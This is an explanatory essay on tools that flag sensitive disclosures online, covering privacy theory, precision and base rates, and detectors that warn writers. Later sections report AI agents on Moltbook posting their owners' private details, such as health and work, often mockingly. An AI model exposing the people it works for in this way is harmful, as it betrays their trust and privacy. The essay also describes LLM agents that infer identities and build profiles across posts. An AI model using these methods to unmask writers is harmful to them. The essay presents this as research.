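# Social media monitoring tools that flag sensitive disclosures: privacy, protection and surveillance

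## How monitoring tools work, and what makes a flag wrong

Social media monitoring tools scan what people post, search for or write online and mark, or "flag", anything that looks sensitive, such as a suicidal thought, a health condition, a sexual orientation, or a detail that reveals who an anonymous writer is. Self-disclosure is personal information that people reveal about themselves in what they write or share. The recipient of a flag is the person or organization that learns of it.

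These tools are usually built because people disclose things online that they have not told a doctor. *Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Dutch youth forum, cites research in which over two-thirds of people who died by suicide had had no contact with professional mental health care in the year before. Teenagers often tell their peers on social media first. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 1.2 million users a week have conversations with its AI that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

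The usual worry is that these tools must search everyone's posts to find the few people who disclose something sensitive, and then tell someone about them. This creates two largely unrelated problems. A flag can be wrong about the writer, or it can be accurate but reach someone who should never have had the information.

### The steps from post to response

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines AI companies that report users to the police without being asked. It divides the process into five stages: the conversation, automated detection, review by staff, referral to the authorities, and what the authorities then do with the material. Tools that scan social media work in much the same order. Splitting detection into smaller steps is useful because most of the technical choices are made at that stage.

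Monitoring tools first collect posts. A platform can scan them on its own servers, while an outsider has to copy them, usually with a program that downloads pages in bulk. Blum and colleagues collected over 37,000 posts, along with their replies, from De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support forum for 12- to 18-year-olds. They had the forum's agreement and replaced usernames with pseudonyms. Collection alone can expose people, because scattered posts reveal more together than separately. *Revealing Cumulative Risks in Online Personal Information* (Nicol, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that joined dating-site posts to fitness-tracker data. The combined data showed where people lived, whether they lived alone and when they were out exercising, and stalkers used it.

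The next step is scoring, and the simplest method is a list of keywords. In an account of its suicide-prevention work, Facebook (2018) gives the example "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". A human reader would probably not take this as a cry of distress, but a keyword list would flag it. As a rough measure of the problem, annotators judged that 138 of 707 posts on the Dutch forum with tags such as "suicide" or "suicidal thoughts", about a fifth, did not express suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Keywords can also miss people who use none of the listed words, although the researchers found only one such post in a sample of 200 from this forum.

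The alternative is a trained model, a program that learns from many examples of what its makers do and don't want to find, then scores each new text. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* describes training on posts that friends and family had reported, along with the company's reviewers' decisions on those posts. Such a model combines many weak signals instead of relying on one strong one, as a word list does.

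A monitoring tool can also infer things the writer has not said. Dutch researchers built EARLY-SIB to predict whether a forum user would later write about suicidal thoughts, using only the user's posts and replies from before any such message. When a prediction like that is correct, the system's operator has information that a teenager may not have shared with anyone.

Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, show how this choice can change the result. If a model gives an 80% probability that a label fits a person, the person gets the label with a threshold of 79% but not with one of 81%, even though nothing about the person has changed.

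Many systems then have a human reviewer check the flag before it reaches its final recipient. This removes some mistakes, but it also means that a stranger reads the post to decide whether the writer is dangerous or in danger.

The person who receives the flag may then act on it. The response can range from a message with a helpline number to a wellness check, in which police or other responders visit someone to see whether they are safe. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019), a law review article, lists unnecessary confinement and violent confrontations with police among the risks. It also lists the passing of sensitive data to advertisers and data brokers, which can happen even when the flag is correct.

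A note that a person was once suicidal stays in a company's or school's files after the crisis has ended, and whoever holds the file can find new uses for it. Using a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it is called function creep.

Cheon and colleagues recount a case from September 2026 that involved nearly all of these steps. A woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, the company told the authorities, and officers arrested her on a charge of making written threats. At each step, the messages reached someone new or were used for a new purpose. Software processed them first to produce a reply and then to detect danger. Employees then read them, and they later became possible evidence in a criminal case. Cheon and colleagues compare each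 step with the original conversation, not just with the previous step, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

The same paper describes a case that ended differently. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account whose owner had used it for conversations about gun violence, but did not notify law enforcement. In February 2026, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Even after a company detects a case, it may not tell anyone, because the decision to do so has its own threshold.

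### Why "it was public anyway" does not settle the matter

People who run monitoring tools often answer privacy complaints by pointing out that anyone could have read the posts. The best-known reply is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which sets out to explain why watching people in public places, or collecting publicly available data about them, can still violate their privacy. Nissenbaum argues that people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting where they shared it, which she calls contextual integrity. On this account, privacy requires neither secrecy nor complete control, so people can share a great deal and still keep their privacy.

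A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the subject (whom the information is about), the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) uses the example of a mortgage application. A credit bureau (the sender) gives a bank (the recipient) the fields of the applicant's credit report, on the condition that the applicant (the subject) has signed a waiver. Control by the subject, which many people take to be the whole of privacy, is only one possible condition. Others include "in confidence", "as required by law" and "sold".

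Nobody can judge a flow until all five are specified. According to Cheon and colleagues, changing even one creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. For example, three people might read this invented post in an open online support group: "I was diagnosed with depression in March and there are weeks I can't get out of bed."

| | Support group | Employer | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
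| Sender | The writer | A firm that screens job applicants | The platform, or a monitoring contractor |
| Subject | The writer | The writer | The writer |
| Recipient | Other members | A hiring manager | An officer |
| Type of information | An account of an illness | Evidence about fitness for work | A possible sign of danger |
| Condition of sharing | Offered in return for support | Without the writer's knowledge | Without the writer's request, perhaps as an emergency |

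The words are identical in every column, but the subject is the only parameter that stays the same. The second and third readers could see the post because it was public, but that doesn't settle whether a hiring manager is a fit recipient for somebody's diagnosis. Engelmann and Nissenbaum make this complaint about data brokers, and about companies such as Clearview AI and OpenAI, which have defended their collection of data by calling it "publicly available". That defence leaves out who receives the data, in what capacity and on what terms.

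The employer in the table is a realistic example. Nicol and colleagues cite research that up to 80% of employers and recruitment agencies use social media content to assess candidates, and another study in which being open online about health conditions or pregnancy could harm an applicant's chances. Sensitive information also leaks without a company's involvement. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Criado and Such, 2015) mentions a person who faced threats to cut off family ties after information about their sexuality spread from a circle of friends to their family.

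Nissenbaum accepts that new flows of information can improve on old ones, and she proposes comparing them in three layers. The first is the interests of the people affected, including any shift in power between them. The second is wider values such as fairness and civil liberties. The third is the purposes of the setting itself. For example, a support group exists so that people with depression can talk about it. If employers read along, members will write less, which hurts people who never posted as well as those who did. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about medicine: when patients avoid diagnosis because too many people can see their records, others suffer too. The theory has critics (one article is called *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*), but readers need not accept all of it to see that the table describes three different events.

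The police column is the hardest to judge. A police visit may serve the writer's interests better than following the group's norms if the writer is about to die, but it is an intrusion with no benefit if the writer is describing a bad month. Which case is more typical depends on how often the flags are right.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A tool with low precision over-flags, marking material that needed no attention (false positives). Recall is the share of the cases the tool is meant to find that it actually flags, so a tool with low recall under-flags and misses material that did need attention (false negatives). The base rate is how common those cases are among everything the tool scans, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

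When real risk is rare, even a tool with a low error rate can raise mostly false flags. In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000,000 posts show a real risk of suicide, a base rate of 0.01%. A tool that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 correct flags, misses 10 posts and raises 9,999 false flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read about 112 flagged posts for each one that showed a real risk.

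| | Posts with real risk | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of other posts wrongly flagged | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% of other posts wrongly flagged | 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 1% wrongly flagged, half of all posts risky | 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | about 99% |

Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth of its original value is a large technical improvement, but it raises precision only to about 8%, so eleven flags in twelve are still wrong. The last row shows the same tool as the first, but on a test set in which half the posts are risky, where it looks nearly perfect. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a tool that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.99% of the original million posts.

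Recall divided by the false-flag rate is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that the risk is real. For the invented tool, it is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds before the flag were 100 to 999,900, and multiplying them by 90 gives 90 to 9,999, the same answer as before.

In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. They calculated that with a ratio of 10, 0.1% of flags would be correct for suicide in the general population, where the base rate is 0.01% a year. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 17% of flags would be correct for suicide (base rate 2%) and 66% for repeated self-harm (base rate 16%). The studies mostly used hospital, insurance and registry records to predict later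 events, which is harder than recognising distress in a post someone has just written. Their ratios therefore do not carry over directly to social media, but the share of correct flags there also depends on the base rate.

Spittal and colleagues also warn that test samples split evenly between cases and controls inflate precision, as the last row of the table shows. A sample can differ from the real world for good reasons. Krishnan and colleagues drew all 516 of their posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and chose them partly to fill out under-represented levels of severity. They say nobody should use the sample's mix to project how many alerts a deployed tool would raise or how many would be right.

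The Dutch forum comes closer to real conditions. Fewer than 4% of its users went on to write about suicidal thoughts or behaviour after some earlier activity. EARLY-SIB identified 71% of them, and 10% of its flags were correct, compared with 4% when users were picked at random. Troubled teenagers go to this forum to ask for help, so the base rate on a general-purpose platform would presumably be far lower.

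### Where to put the threshold

Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false flags but misses more real cases, and lowering it does the opposite. Spittal and colleagues found that when a tool marks only the top few per cent of scores as high-risk, it is likely to miss more people than it finds. No threshold avoids both errors, so the choice depends on how bad each one is.

Call the cost of a false flag C_false and the cost of a missed case C_miss, and let p be the probability that a given post reflects real risk. A flag does harm only if the writer was in no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving the post alone does harm only if the danger was real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the better choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives the rule:

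p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general result for classifiers, of which this is a simple case. The losses need not be financial. If a missed case counts as 99 times worse than a false flag, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), so the tool should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being real. It can therefore make sense to act on a possibility that is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that declines a very large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

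Even if each catch prevents 99 times as much harm as a false flag causes, the hypothetical tool in the table's first row does slightly more harm than good. Its 9,999 false flags cause 9,999 units of harm, while its 90 catches prevent 90 × 99, or 8,910. The version with the lower false-flag rate causes about 1,000 units of harm and prevents the same 8,910, so it is clearly worth using under this weighting.

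The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how bad each kind of error is relative to the other. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, consider a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. Anyone who sets a threshold on a monitoring tool makes the same kind of judgement. A threshold of 50%, which standard learning methods use implicitly, treats a missed suicide and a false alarm as equally bad.

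The first of two conditions is that p has to be a real probability, and a model's score often isn't one. Because real cases are so rare, developers commonly train on a balanced set of examples, as Blum and colleagues did. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the resulting scores. If a model trained on half-and-half data gives a post a score of 0.9, but only one post in 10,000 is a real case where the model is used, the corrected probability is about 0.09%. An operator who took the 0.9 at face value would overestimate the probability by a factor of a thousand.

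The simple rule's second condition, that a correct flag does no harm, is easier to overlook, and the employer reading the support group shows that it can be false. Elkan's general version includes this harm as C_hit, which makes the threshold C_false / (C_false + C_miss − C_hit). If a false flag does 1 unit of harm, a miss 99 and a correct flag 49, the threshold roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. If a correct flag does as much harm as a miss, no probability is high enough to justify flagging. C_hit may be close to zero when a suicidal post reaches a competent helper, but it could be the main consideration when a flag would reveal someone's sexuality to a hostile family.

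Researchers can count how many police visits end badly, but someone still has to make a value judgement about how many people it is acceptable to frighten in order to avoid missing a death. Blum and colleagues are open about their judgement. They call the application "life-critical" and rank recall above precision, arguing that missing someone does much more harm than checking a false positive. That ranking is reasonable if a false positive leads only to a quiet check by whoever receives the flag.

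The cost of a false flag depends heavily on who that recipient is. Suppose a missed case costs 1,000 units whoever the tool might have told. A needless message to the writer, who can close it and carry on, might cost 1 unit, and the threshold is then about 0.1%. A needless visit from armed police might cost 100, which puts the threshold at about 9%. A tool with 5% precision would be well worth running in the first arrangement and indefensible in the second. (The cost of a miss varies as well, since a recipient who cannot help saves nobody.)

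A single yes-or-no flag makes it hard to take such differences into account. Krishnan and colleagues had a psychiatrist sort the Reddit posts in their study into four levels of severity, then ran OpenAI's moderation tool over them. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.860 at separating the two lower levels from the two higher ones. Its average across the four levels was only 0.395, and it put too many posts in the most severe category. Someone who wishes not to exist and someone who has the pills and has picked a night need different responses, but a recipient who cannot tell them apart will send both of them the same thing, whether an ambulance or a helpline number.

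Monitoring tools have sent flags to the person who wrote the post, that person's followers, the platform (which may call emergency services), parents, schools, and the state.

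## Detectors that warn only the writer

A flag is least intrusive when only the writer sees it. A program checks a draft and highlights the parts that reveal something personal, and the writer decides whether to post, edit or delete it. Most of these tools come from university research on Reddit, where people discuss illness, money and family trouble under pseudonyms. They are meant to protect the pseudonym, since a reader who combines an age, a town and a diagnosis may be able to identify the writer.

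A needless warning does the writer little harm, but people stop reading warnings they find pointless, and some may decide not to post at all.

### Marking the words that reveal something

*Reducing Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures with Language Models* (Dou, Krsek and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that marks the exact words of a disclosure. Many earlier tools classified whole sentences or posts, which doesn't show the writer of a long post which detail to change.

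Two annotators read 10,000 randomly chosen Reddit posts, excluding adult content, and found self-disclosures in 2,415 of them (about 24%). Because disclosures are this common, this kind of detector largely avoids the low base rate problem that makes most suicide flags wrong. Seven annotators then marked about 4,800 spans (stretches of text) in those posts and sorted them into 19 categories, 13 for attributes such as age, location and sexual orientation, and 6 for experiences such as health, family and finances. Health was the most common category, with 783 spans. Names accounted for 21 spans and contact details for 14, so a tool that looked only for those would have missed more than 99% of what the annotators marked.

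The team scored the detector with a measure called partial-span F1. A highlight counts as correct if it contains the annotators' span or lies inside it, and if the overlap covers more than half of the longer of the two. Suppose an annotator marked "I live in the UK". A highlight on "live in the UK" covers four of the five words and passes, while one on "the UK" covers two of the five and fails. With precision (P) and recall (R) counted in this way, the score is:

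F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best version, a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa, averaged 65.7 out of 100. GPT-4, given only instructions, averaged 57.7. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores show what was possible then. Scores also varied widely by category, from 82 for race and nationality to 43 for relationship status, and some are based on very few examples. The test set had eight spans about race or nationality and twelve about sexual orientation.

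A user can't tell from an F1 of 65 which mistakes to expect. A detector scores about 65 if it finds 94% of disclosures but half its flags are wrong, which would annoy people. It also scores about 65 if 94% of its flags are right but it finds only half of the disclosures, which would falsely reassure them. Human judgement also limits these detectors. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

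### What Reddit users made of the flags

Dou and colleagues interviewed 21 Reddit users for about two hours each to see whether anyone would want such a tool. Each participant brought one of their own posts that had raised privacy concerns and wrote another that they had hesitated to publish. The researchers ran both posts through the detector, showed participants what it highlighted, and asked where they agreed.

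The researchers classified 82% of participants as having a positive view of the model, and 62% wanted to use it on their own posts. Participants liked seeing the exact words that gave something away, and more than half said the highlights made them reflect on what they had written. They gave these opinions while looking at posts they were already worried about, so the results don't show whether they would keep the tool switched on for a year or disclose any less.

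Participants also rejected many of the highlights, often because the model had correctly found personal information that they didn't consider risky. Four of the 21 thought the model was over-sensitive for this reason, and one predicted that users would get "fed up and irritated". An F1 score doesn't capture these complaints, because it counts a flag as correct if it matches the annotators' labels, even when the writer sees no risk.

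Five participants wanted the tool to take account of the forum. People in r/diabetes expect others to talk about having diabetes, so a health flag there gives the writer no new information. A location flag is similarly unhelpful in a forum about a city. Most people posting there live in the city or are about to visit it, and the forum's name would still identify the city if the writer deleted it from the post.

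Some people had deliberately falsified details, for example to make themselves harder to identify. A detector flags a false age just as it flags a real one, so a writer who followed its advice would remove a detail meant to protect them. Participants suggested that the tool could learn to work with such tactics, and the researchers raised the possibility of offering "strategic falsehoods" as replacements. These might suit a story about a rude neighbour better than a request for medical advice, where a wrong age can lead to a wrong answer.

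These objections support a broader case against paternalistic tools, which treat disclosure itself as a mistake. A 16-year-old who asks how to come out to their parents has to mention their age and sexuality to get a useful reply. Usually only the writer knows why a detail is there, who must not recognise it, and what would be lost by leaving it out. A tool can show the writer information they lack, such as how easily a combination of details could identify them, but it has no good basis for deciding that they should not post.

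Du, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Context-Aware Privacy Enhancing Technologies for Online Self-Disclosure*, tried to supply some of the missing context. They studied how the topic, a group's norms, other members' behaviour and the size of the audience relate to what people share in several Reddit communities. They then built a browser extension that detects self-disclosure as someone posts and shows them this context. This suits the diabetes forum better than a highlight alone, but norms are an imperfect guide because many members may share their age and town without having thought about who else reads the forum.

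### Rewriting a disclosure

About a quarter of the people interviewed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon asked for help with rewording, so the researchers built a second tool that replaces a marked phrase with a vaguer one and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. It turns "Im 16F" into "I'm a teenage girl", and "I just turned 32 last month" into "I recently entered my early 30s".

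In a preliminary comparison, GPT-4 rewrote 100 sentences in several ways and two annotators ranked the results. Ordinary paraphrasing came last in 66% of cases, since it changes the wording but tends to keep the facts. Dou and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, to offer three alternatives for each phrase. Annotators reviewed 60 disclosures and gave the best versions about 3.2 out of 5 for removing detail and 4 out of 5 for preserving the message. The score for removing detail is weak evidence of actual protection, because it measures how much vaguer the text seemed to a reader and nobody tried to identify the writers from the new versions.

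*Beyond PII* (2025) comes closer to such a test, because it examined whether rewriting stopped a language model from inferring facts about the writer. Participants judged the risk reasonably well for location and relationship status. They consistently missed it for occupation, and did no better than chance for the other attributes. Most then paraphrased, which again worked poorly. Leaving details out, generalising and adding ambiguity worked better, but fewer people thought of these methods. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked far more inferences than the participants' own, while Rescriber, a dedicated privacy tool, did somewhat worse than the participants. When either program succeeded, it preserved the original meaning better than people did.

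A writer also has to choose which of the highlighted details to change. Dou and colleagues trained a model to rate whether each detail could be removed, could be made vaguer or had to stay, and reported 80% accuracy. But the test was lenient, because it counted a rating as correct if it matched any one of three annotators, who all agreed in only 24% of cases. They gave two different answers in 65% and three in 11%. If the test examples had the same mix, picking one of the three ratings at random would be right about 62% of the time.

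### Telling writers how identifiable they are

A highlight marks a detail without showing how much it matters. Several of the same researchers have since worked on population risk estimates, which give the writer a rough count of the people who fit everything in the post. In an example from *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026), a woman in the United States is one of about 170 million people. If she adds that she plays tennis, she is one of about 11 million.

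Call the number of matching people k and the population N. For details A, B and C:

k = N × P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Here P(A) is the share of the population that A describes, and each later term is the share among people who fit the earlier details. These conditions matter when details are related. Nearly everyone who is pregnant is a woman, so multiplying the share of women by the share of pregnant people would give about half the true number. A 2025 method called BRANCH has a language model choose an order for the details and decide which depend on which. As *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) explains, the model then estimates each share from what it has learned about demographics, and the method multiplies the shares by the population. The final number can look more exact than it is, because every share is a model's estimate.

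To continue the example with invented shares, suppose that one in 110 of the tennis players lives in Arkansas and one in 75 of those is 22 years old. That leaves about 1,200 to 1,400 women. Naming the court where she plays would leave very few, although none of these details is a secret on its own.

Krsek and colleagues tested how people might react to such numbers. They drew 20 unfinished comics, combining five ways of presenting the estimate with four threats to an anonymous writer, and showed three to each of 44 Reddit users, who wrote what the character would do next. In 74% of the outcomes, the estimate made the character more aware of the risk, and most characters edited their posts moderately. In 79 of the 132 stories, the character avoided identification. Other characters became anxious or censored themselves more than they needed to. The researchers therefore recommend explaining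 in plain language where the number comes from and how somebody could exploit the details, and always suggesting something to do about the risk, including other places to find support.

The stories were about invented people, so a participant's happy ending is not evidence that real posts became safer. A post can also have a very high k among 340 million Americans and still be instantly recognisable to the person the writer most wants to avoid, such as a partner who was part of the argument it describes.

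### How often people disclose, and about whom

*Unpacking the Layers* (2025) measures the scale of the problem on Reddit. It covers people who posted in any of the ten largest forums, such as r/funny and r/movies, in early 2021, and includes everything they posted anywhere on the site over nine months. After likely bots were removed, the dataset contained about 16 million posts by 364,000 users. A classifier labelled each post for 11 types of disclosure.

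Half of the users disclosed something in at least 10% of their posts, and a quarter did so in at least 23%. Users revealed an average of four types of information over the period. Health, location and relationships were the most common. Age and gender tended to appear together because Reddit users often introduce themselves with a tag such as "30F". The users were selected from ten forums, none of which is a support group, so disclosure seems to be a normal part of using the site.

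The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The classifier achieved a respectable F1 score of 0.83, but the researchers hand-labelled its examples after ChatGPT had picked them out as likely disclosures. Testing on such examples gives little indication of how often the classifier flags an ordinary post that reveals nothing, and with 16 million posts even a small rate of false flags would raise the totals.

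The same study suggests that disclosure spreads through conversation. People were more likely to reveal something in later weeks if they had received a comment from a member of a forum devoted to a type of disclosure, such as health or relationships. The association was strongest for forums about work. The analysis controls for stable differences between users and for changes over time, but somebody who has just lost a job may both attract more comments from those forums and have more to disclose. If replies do encourage disclosure, a stranger could exploit this by sharing made-up disclosures or having bots do so. The researchers raise this possibility but did not observe it. Posts that mentioned sexual orientation drew about 2.6 times as many comments as posts with no disclosure but a lower share of upvotes, so some of the extra attention may have been hostile.

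Writers expose other people too. More than 88,000 posts contained a word such as "mother", "brother" or "girlfriend", though this is only a keyword count and many of those posts presumably revealed nothing important. In one paraphrased example, a 20-year-old gives the ages of both parents, describes a bad relationship with them, and mentions a hospital appointment that they don't know about. A warning that goes only to the writer leaves the child to decide what to reveal about the parents, who get no warning and have no say.

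The researchers turned their classifier into a browser plugin called InsightWatcher. It scans any text box as the user types, on sites including Facebook and WhatsApp Web, and a small pop-up lists what the text discloses. Because it checks only the text being typed, it works best when a single message contains the whole disclosure.

### Clues that add up across posts

A post may reveal something without stating it. In *Protecting Vulnerable Voices*, Jangra, De and colleagues label both explicit disclosures, such as a date of birth, and implicit ones, such as a mention of uterine cancer, which reveals gender, in a newer set of training data for detectors. They also attached the forum's name to each post, since the name alone can reveal a location or an identity.

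Clues spread across several posts are harder for a detector to catch. A photo of a snack bar, a remark about a delayed train and a screenshot of a delivery map may each be harmless, but together they can narrow down where a person lives. A detector that checks one post at a time cannot catch this, however good it is, because no single post contains the sensitive information.

*What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure the effect. The researchers studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and the Chinese platform Rednote to learn how such clues appear, then created 50 fictional users. For each user, a language model wrote a hidden profile with 28 attributes, chose which would leak, and spread the clues across ten ordinary-looking posts with generated images. Seven annotators corrected the images. Of the 781 leaked attributes, 8% appeared explicitly,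 29% were implicit and 63% required clues from more than one post. These shares reflect the benchmark's design and are not estimates for real accounts.

The main measure is a privacy exposure score, which gives more weight to precise guesses about sensitive matters:

PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each attribute, g measures how specific the correct guess is, from 0 to 1, and s measures how sensitive the fact is for that user, from 1 to 5. In a hypothetical example, a program guesses the right city for someone's home (g = 0.4, s = 5) and identifies a hobby exactly (g = 1, s = 1). Both guesses are correct, but the score is (2 + 1)/6, or 0.5, because the program didn't find the address.

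A method that looked for disclosures post by post and then pooled the results scored 0.28, while Argus, the system built by Peng and colleagues, scored 0.55. Argus skims all the posts and forms guesses, then looks for more evidence on the uncertain ones by reading text in images and searching the web and maps. It adds a guess to the final profile only if the evidence supports it. Part of the gap comes from those search tools, but a single AI agent with the same tools scored 0.44. On the attributes that required several posts, that agent scored 0.39 and Argus 0.56. When the researchers removed the record that links evidence between posts, Argus fell to 0.38, which is good evidence that the linking itself matters.

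GPT-5.5 was both the main model inside Argus and the judge of every system's answers, which could have favoured Argus. The researchers had two people check its judgements on a tenth of the attributes. The two agreed with GPT-5.5 more than 90% of the time, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

A profile is much more dangerous once it has a name attached. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They summarised each person's posts, removed the names, links and handles, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The success rate would probably be lower for people trying to hide their identity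 than for these users, who had linked their accounts openly. The low cost is more worrying, because until recently ordinary pseudonyms were protected mainly by the fact that nobody would spend hours unmasking them.

A detector could warn about clues that add up across posts if it read the user's whole history before each new post. But it would have to build much the same profile it was warning about, and anyone who gained access to the tool would get that profile without having to build it.

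### When software writes the posts

A private warning also relies on the writer being the person at risk, which is no longer always the case. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents run on the OpenClaw framework, which can give them access to their owners' files and past conversations, and they decide what to post. Each agent in the study had a public link to its owner's Twitter account, so a disclosure was tied to an identifiable person from the start.

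The researchers examined 44,588 posts by 10,659 agents. They used Claude Haiku, a language model, to look for personal information about each agent's owner in six areas, excluding anything in an area that the agent's public profile already covered. About 14% of the posts, from 34.6% of the agents, contained a disclosure that the model marked with high confidence. Three-quarters of those posts revealed something about the owner's work, and about a quarter revealed a location. Health came up in only 2.4%, or 151 posts. One agent described its owner's haemophilia and long withdrawal from medication.

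Two of the researchers checked samples of the model's decisions by hand.

| Claude Haiku's decision | Posts | Posts checked | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, high confidence | 6,220 | 376 | 45 (12.0%) |
| Disclosure, medium confidence | 3,381 | 224 | 92 (41.1%) |
| No disclosure | 33,480 | 361 | 6 (1.7%) |

Luo and colleagues call the 12.0% a false-positive rate and the 1.7% a false-negative rate. In the usual sense of those terms they are neither, because they are shares of the flagged and unflagged posts. The 12.0% means that precision was 88%. Recall has to be worked out from the whole table. The high-confidence flags contain about 5,500 real disclosures, the medium-confidence flags about 2,000, and the unflagged posts about 550. Since the main results use only the high-confidence flags, they capture roughly 5,500 of 8,000 disclosures, a recall of about 68%. The classifier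 therefore missed nearly a third of the disclosures, which is a long way from 1.7%. Including the medium-confidence flags would raise recall to about 93% and lower precision to about 78%. (The estimate of missed posts rests on just six examples, so all of these figures are rough.)

It is harder to tell whether the owners minded. Nearly half of the flagged posts had a negative or mocking tone, which few owners would have requested. One owner, a machine-learning researcher, had tweeted only twice, about academic work, but the agent wrote about its owner's mental health treatment. Some owners may have given permission in private settings, and agents can make things up. Agents whose posts more closely resembled their owners' tweets were slightly more likely to disclose something, by 1.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of similarity.

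A tool like InsightWatcher warns the writer with a pop-up in the text box, which doesn't help if an agent writes the post and its owner never sees the box. The nearest equivalent would hold the agent's post until the owner approved it, but owners would lose some of the convenience that led them to use an agent.

### Whether a private warning avoids surveillance

The argument that these tools avoid surveillance is strongest when they run entirely on the writer's own device. The writer is then both the sender and the only recipient, so in terms of contextual integrity, there is no new flow of information. Dou and colleagues preferred small models partly because people may not want to send a sensitive draft elsewhere for checking. Their detector can run locally, but they left the task of shrinking the rewriting model to fit on a personal device for future work.

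InsightWatcher requires no login and does not record what people type. Its published description doesn't specify whether the classifier runs in the browser or on a server. A promise not to keep text is weaker than a design in which the text never leaves the device, because a company can change its policy, suffer a breach or receive a court order. The plugin also reads private messages and drafts that the writer later deletes. If it sends text to a server, the operator could receive more of a person's writing than the social network does.

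ChatGPT protected users best in the *Beyond PII* tests, which gives them a reason to choose it even though it runs on a company's servers. To hide a detail from strangers on Reddit, the writer first has to show it to OpenAI. That may be worthwhile for someone who fears an ex-partner more than a technology company. But the warning no longer goes only to the writer. OpenAI may scan the text itself and, as the Florida case showed for another chatbot, may report what it finds to the police.

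A kind of surveillance also happens before a tool has any users. Jangra and colleagues collected about 402,000 posts and comments by 400 active members of r/lgbt to build training data that would protect people like them. The members had not asked for this. To limit the harm, the researchers used old posts and released synthetic versions, checking, among other things, that a Google search for a synthetic post would not lead to the original. That guards against a casual search, but the agent in the Hacker News experiment did not need matching text because it found people by reasoning about their circumstances. Dou and colleagues replaced names and email addresses before annotation, and they remove a post from the dataset if its author has deleted it.

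Nothing in a detector's model restricts it to the user's own writing. InsightWatcher lets users select any text on a web page, including a stranger's post, and lists the disclosures in it. In the study behind the plugin, researchers ran its classifier over the posts of 364,000 people who had never installed it. They did this to produce statistics, but an employer or a stalker could use the same labels to build files on individuals. A writer can use a population risk estimate to learn that only 40 people match what they disclosed, and someone else could use it to sort a forum by how easy its members are to identify.

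Developers have responded to this in different ways. Dou and colleagues share their models only with researchers who accept ethical conditions, Peng and colleagues restrict access to Argus, and Lermen and colleagues did not publish their agent or its exact instructions. InsightWatcher's developers released their classifier openly, and Jangra and colleagues released their data and code for non-commercial research. Part of the funding for Dou and colleagues came from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, which has an interest in identifying anonymous writers, but the funding is not evidence that anyone has used the detector for that purpose.

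Keeping a model private made more sense when profiling strangers required a specialised one. The Hacker News agent combined commercially available models with ordinary web search, so a determined person can build something similar. Restrictions still slow careless misuse, and they make sense for a system like Argus, which was built to infer as much as possible. For a simple detector that highlights "16F" in a draft, I would give more weight to the teenager it could warn than to the attacker who already has better tools.

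## Samaritans Radar: alerts sent to a person's followers on Twitter

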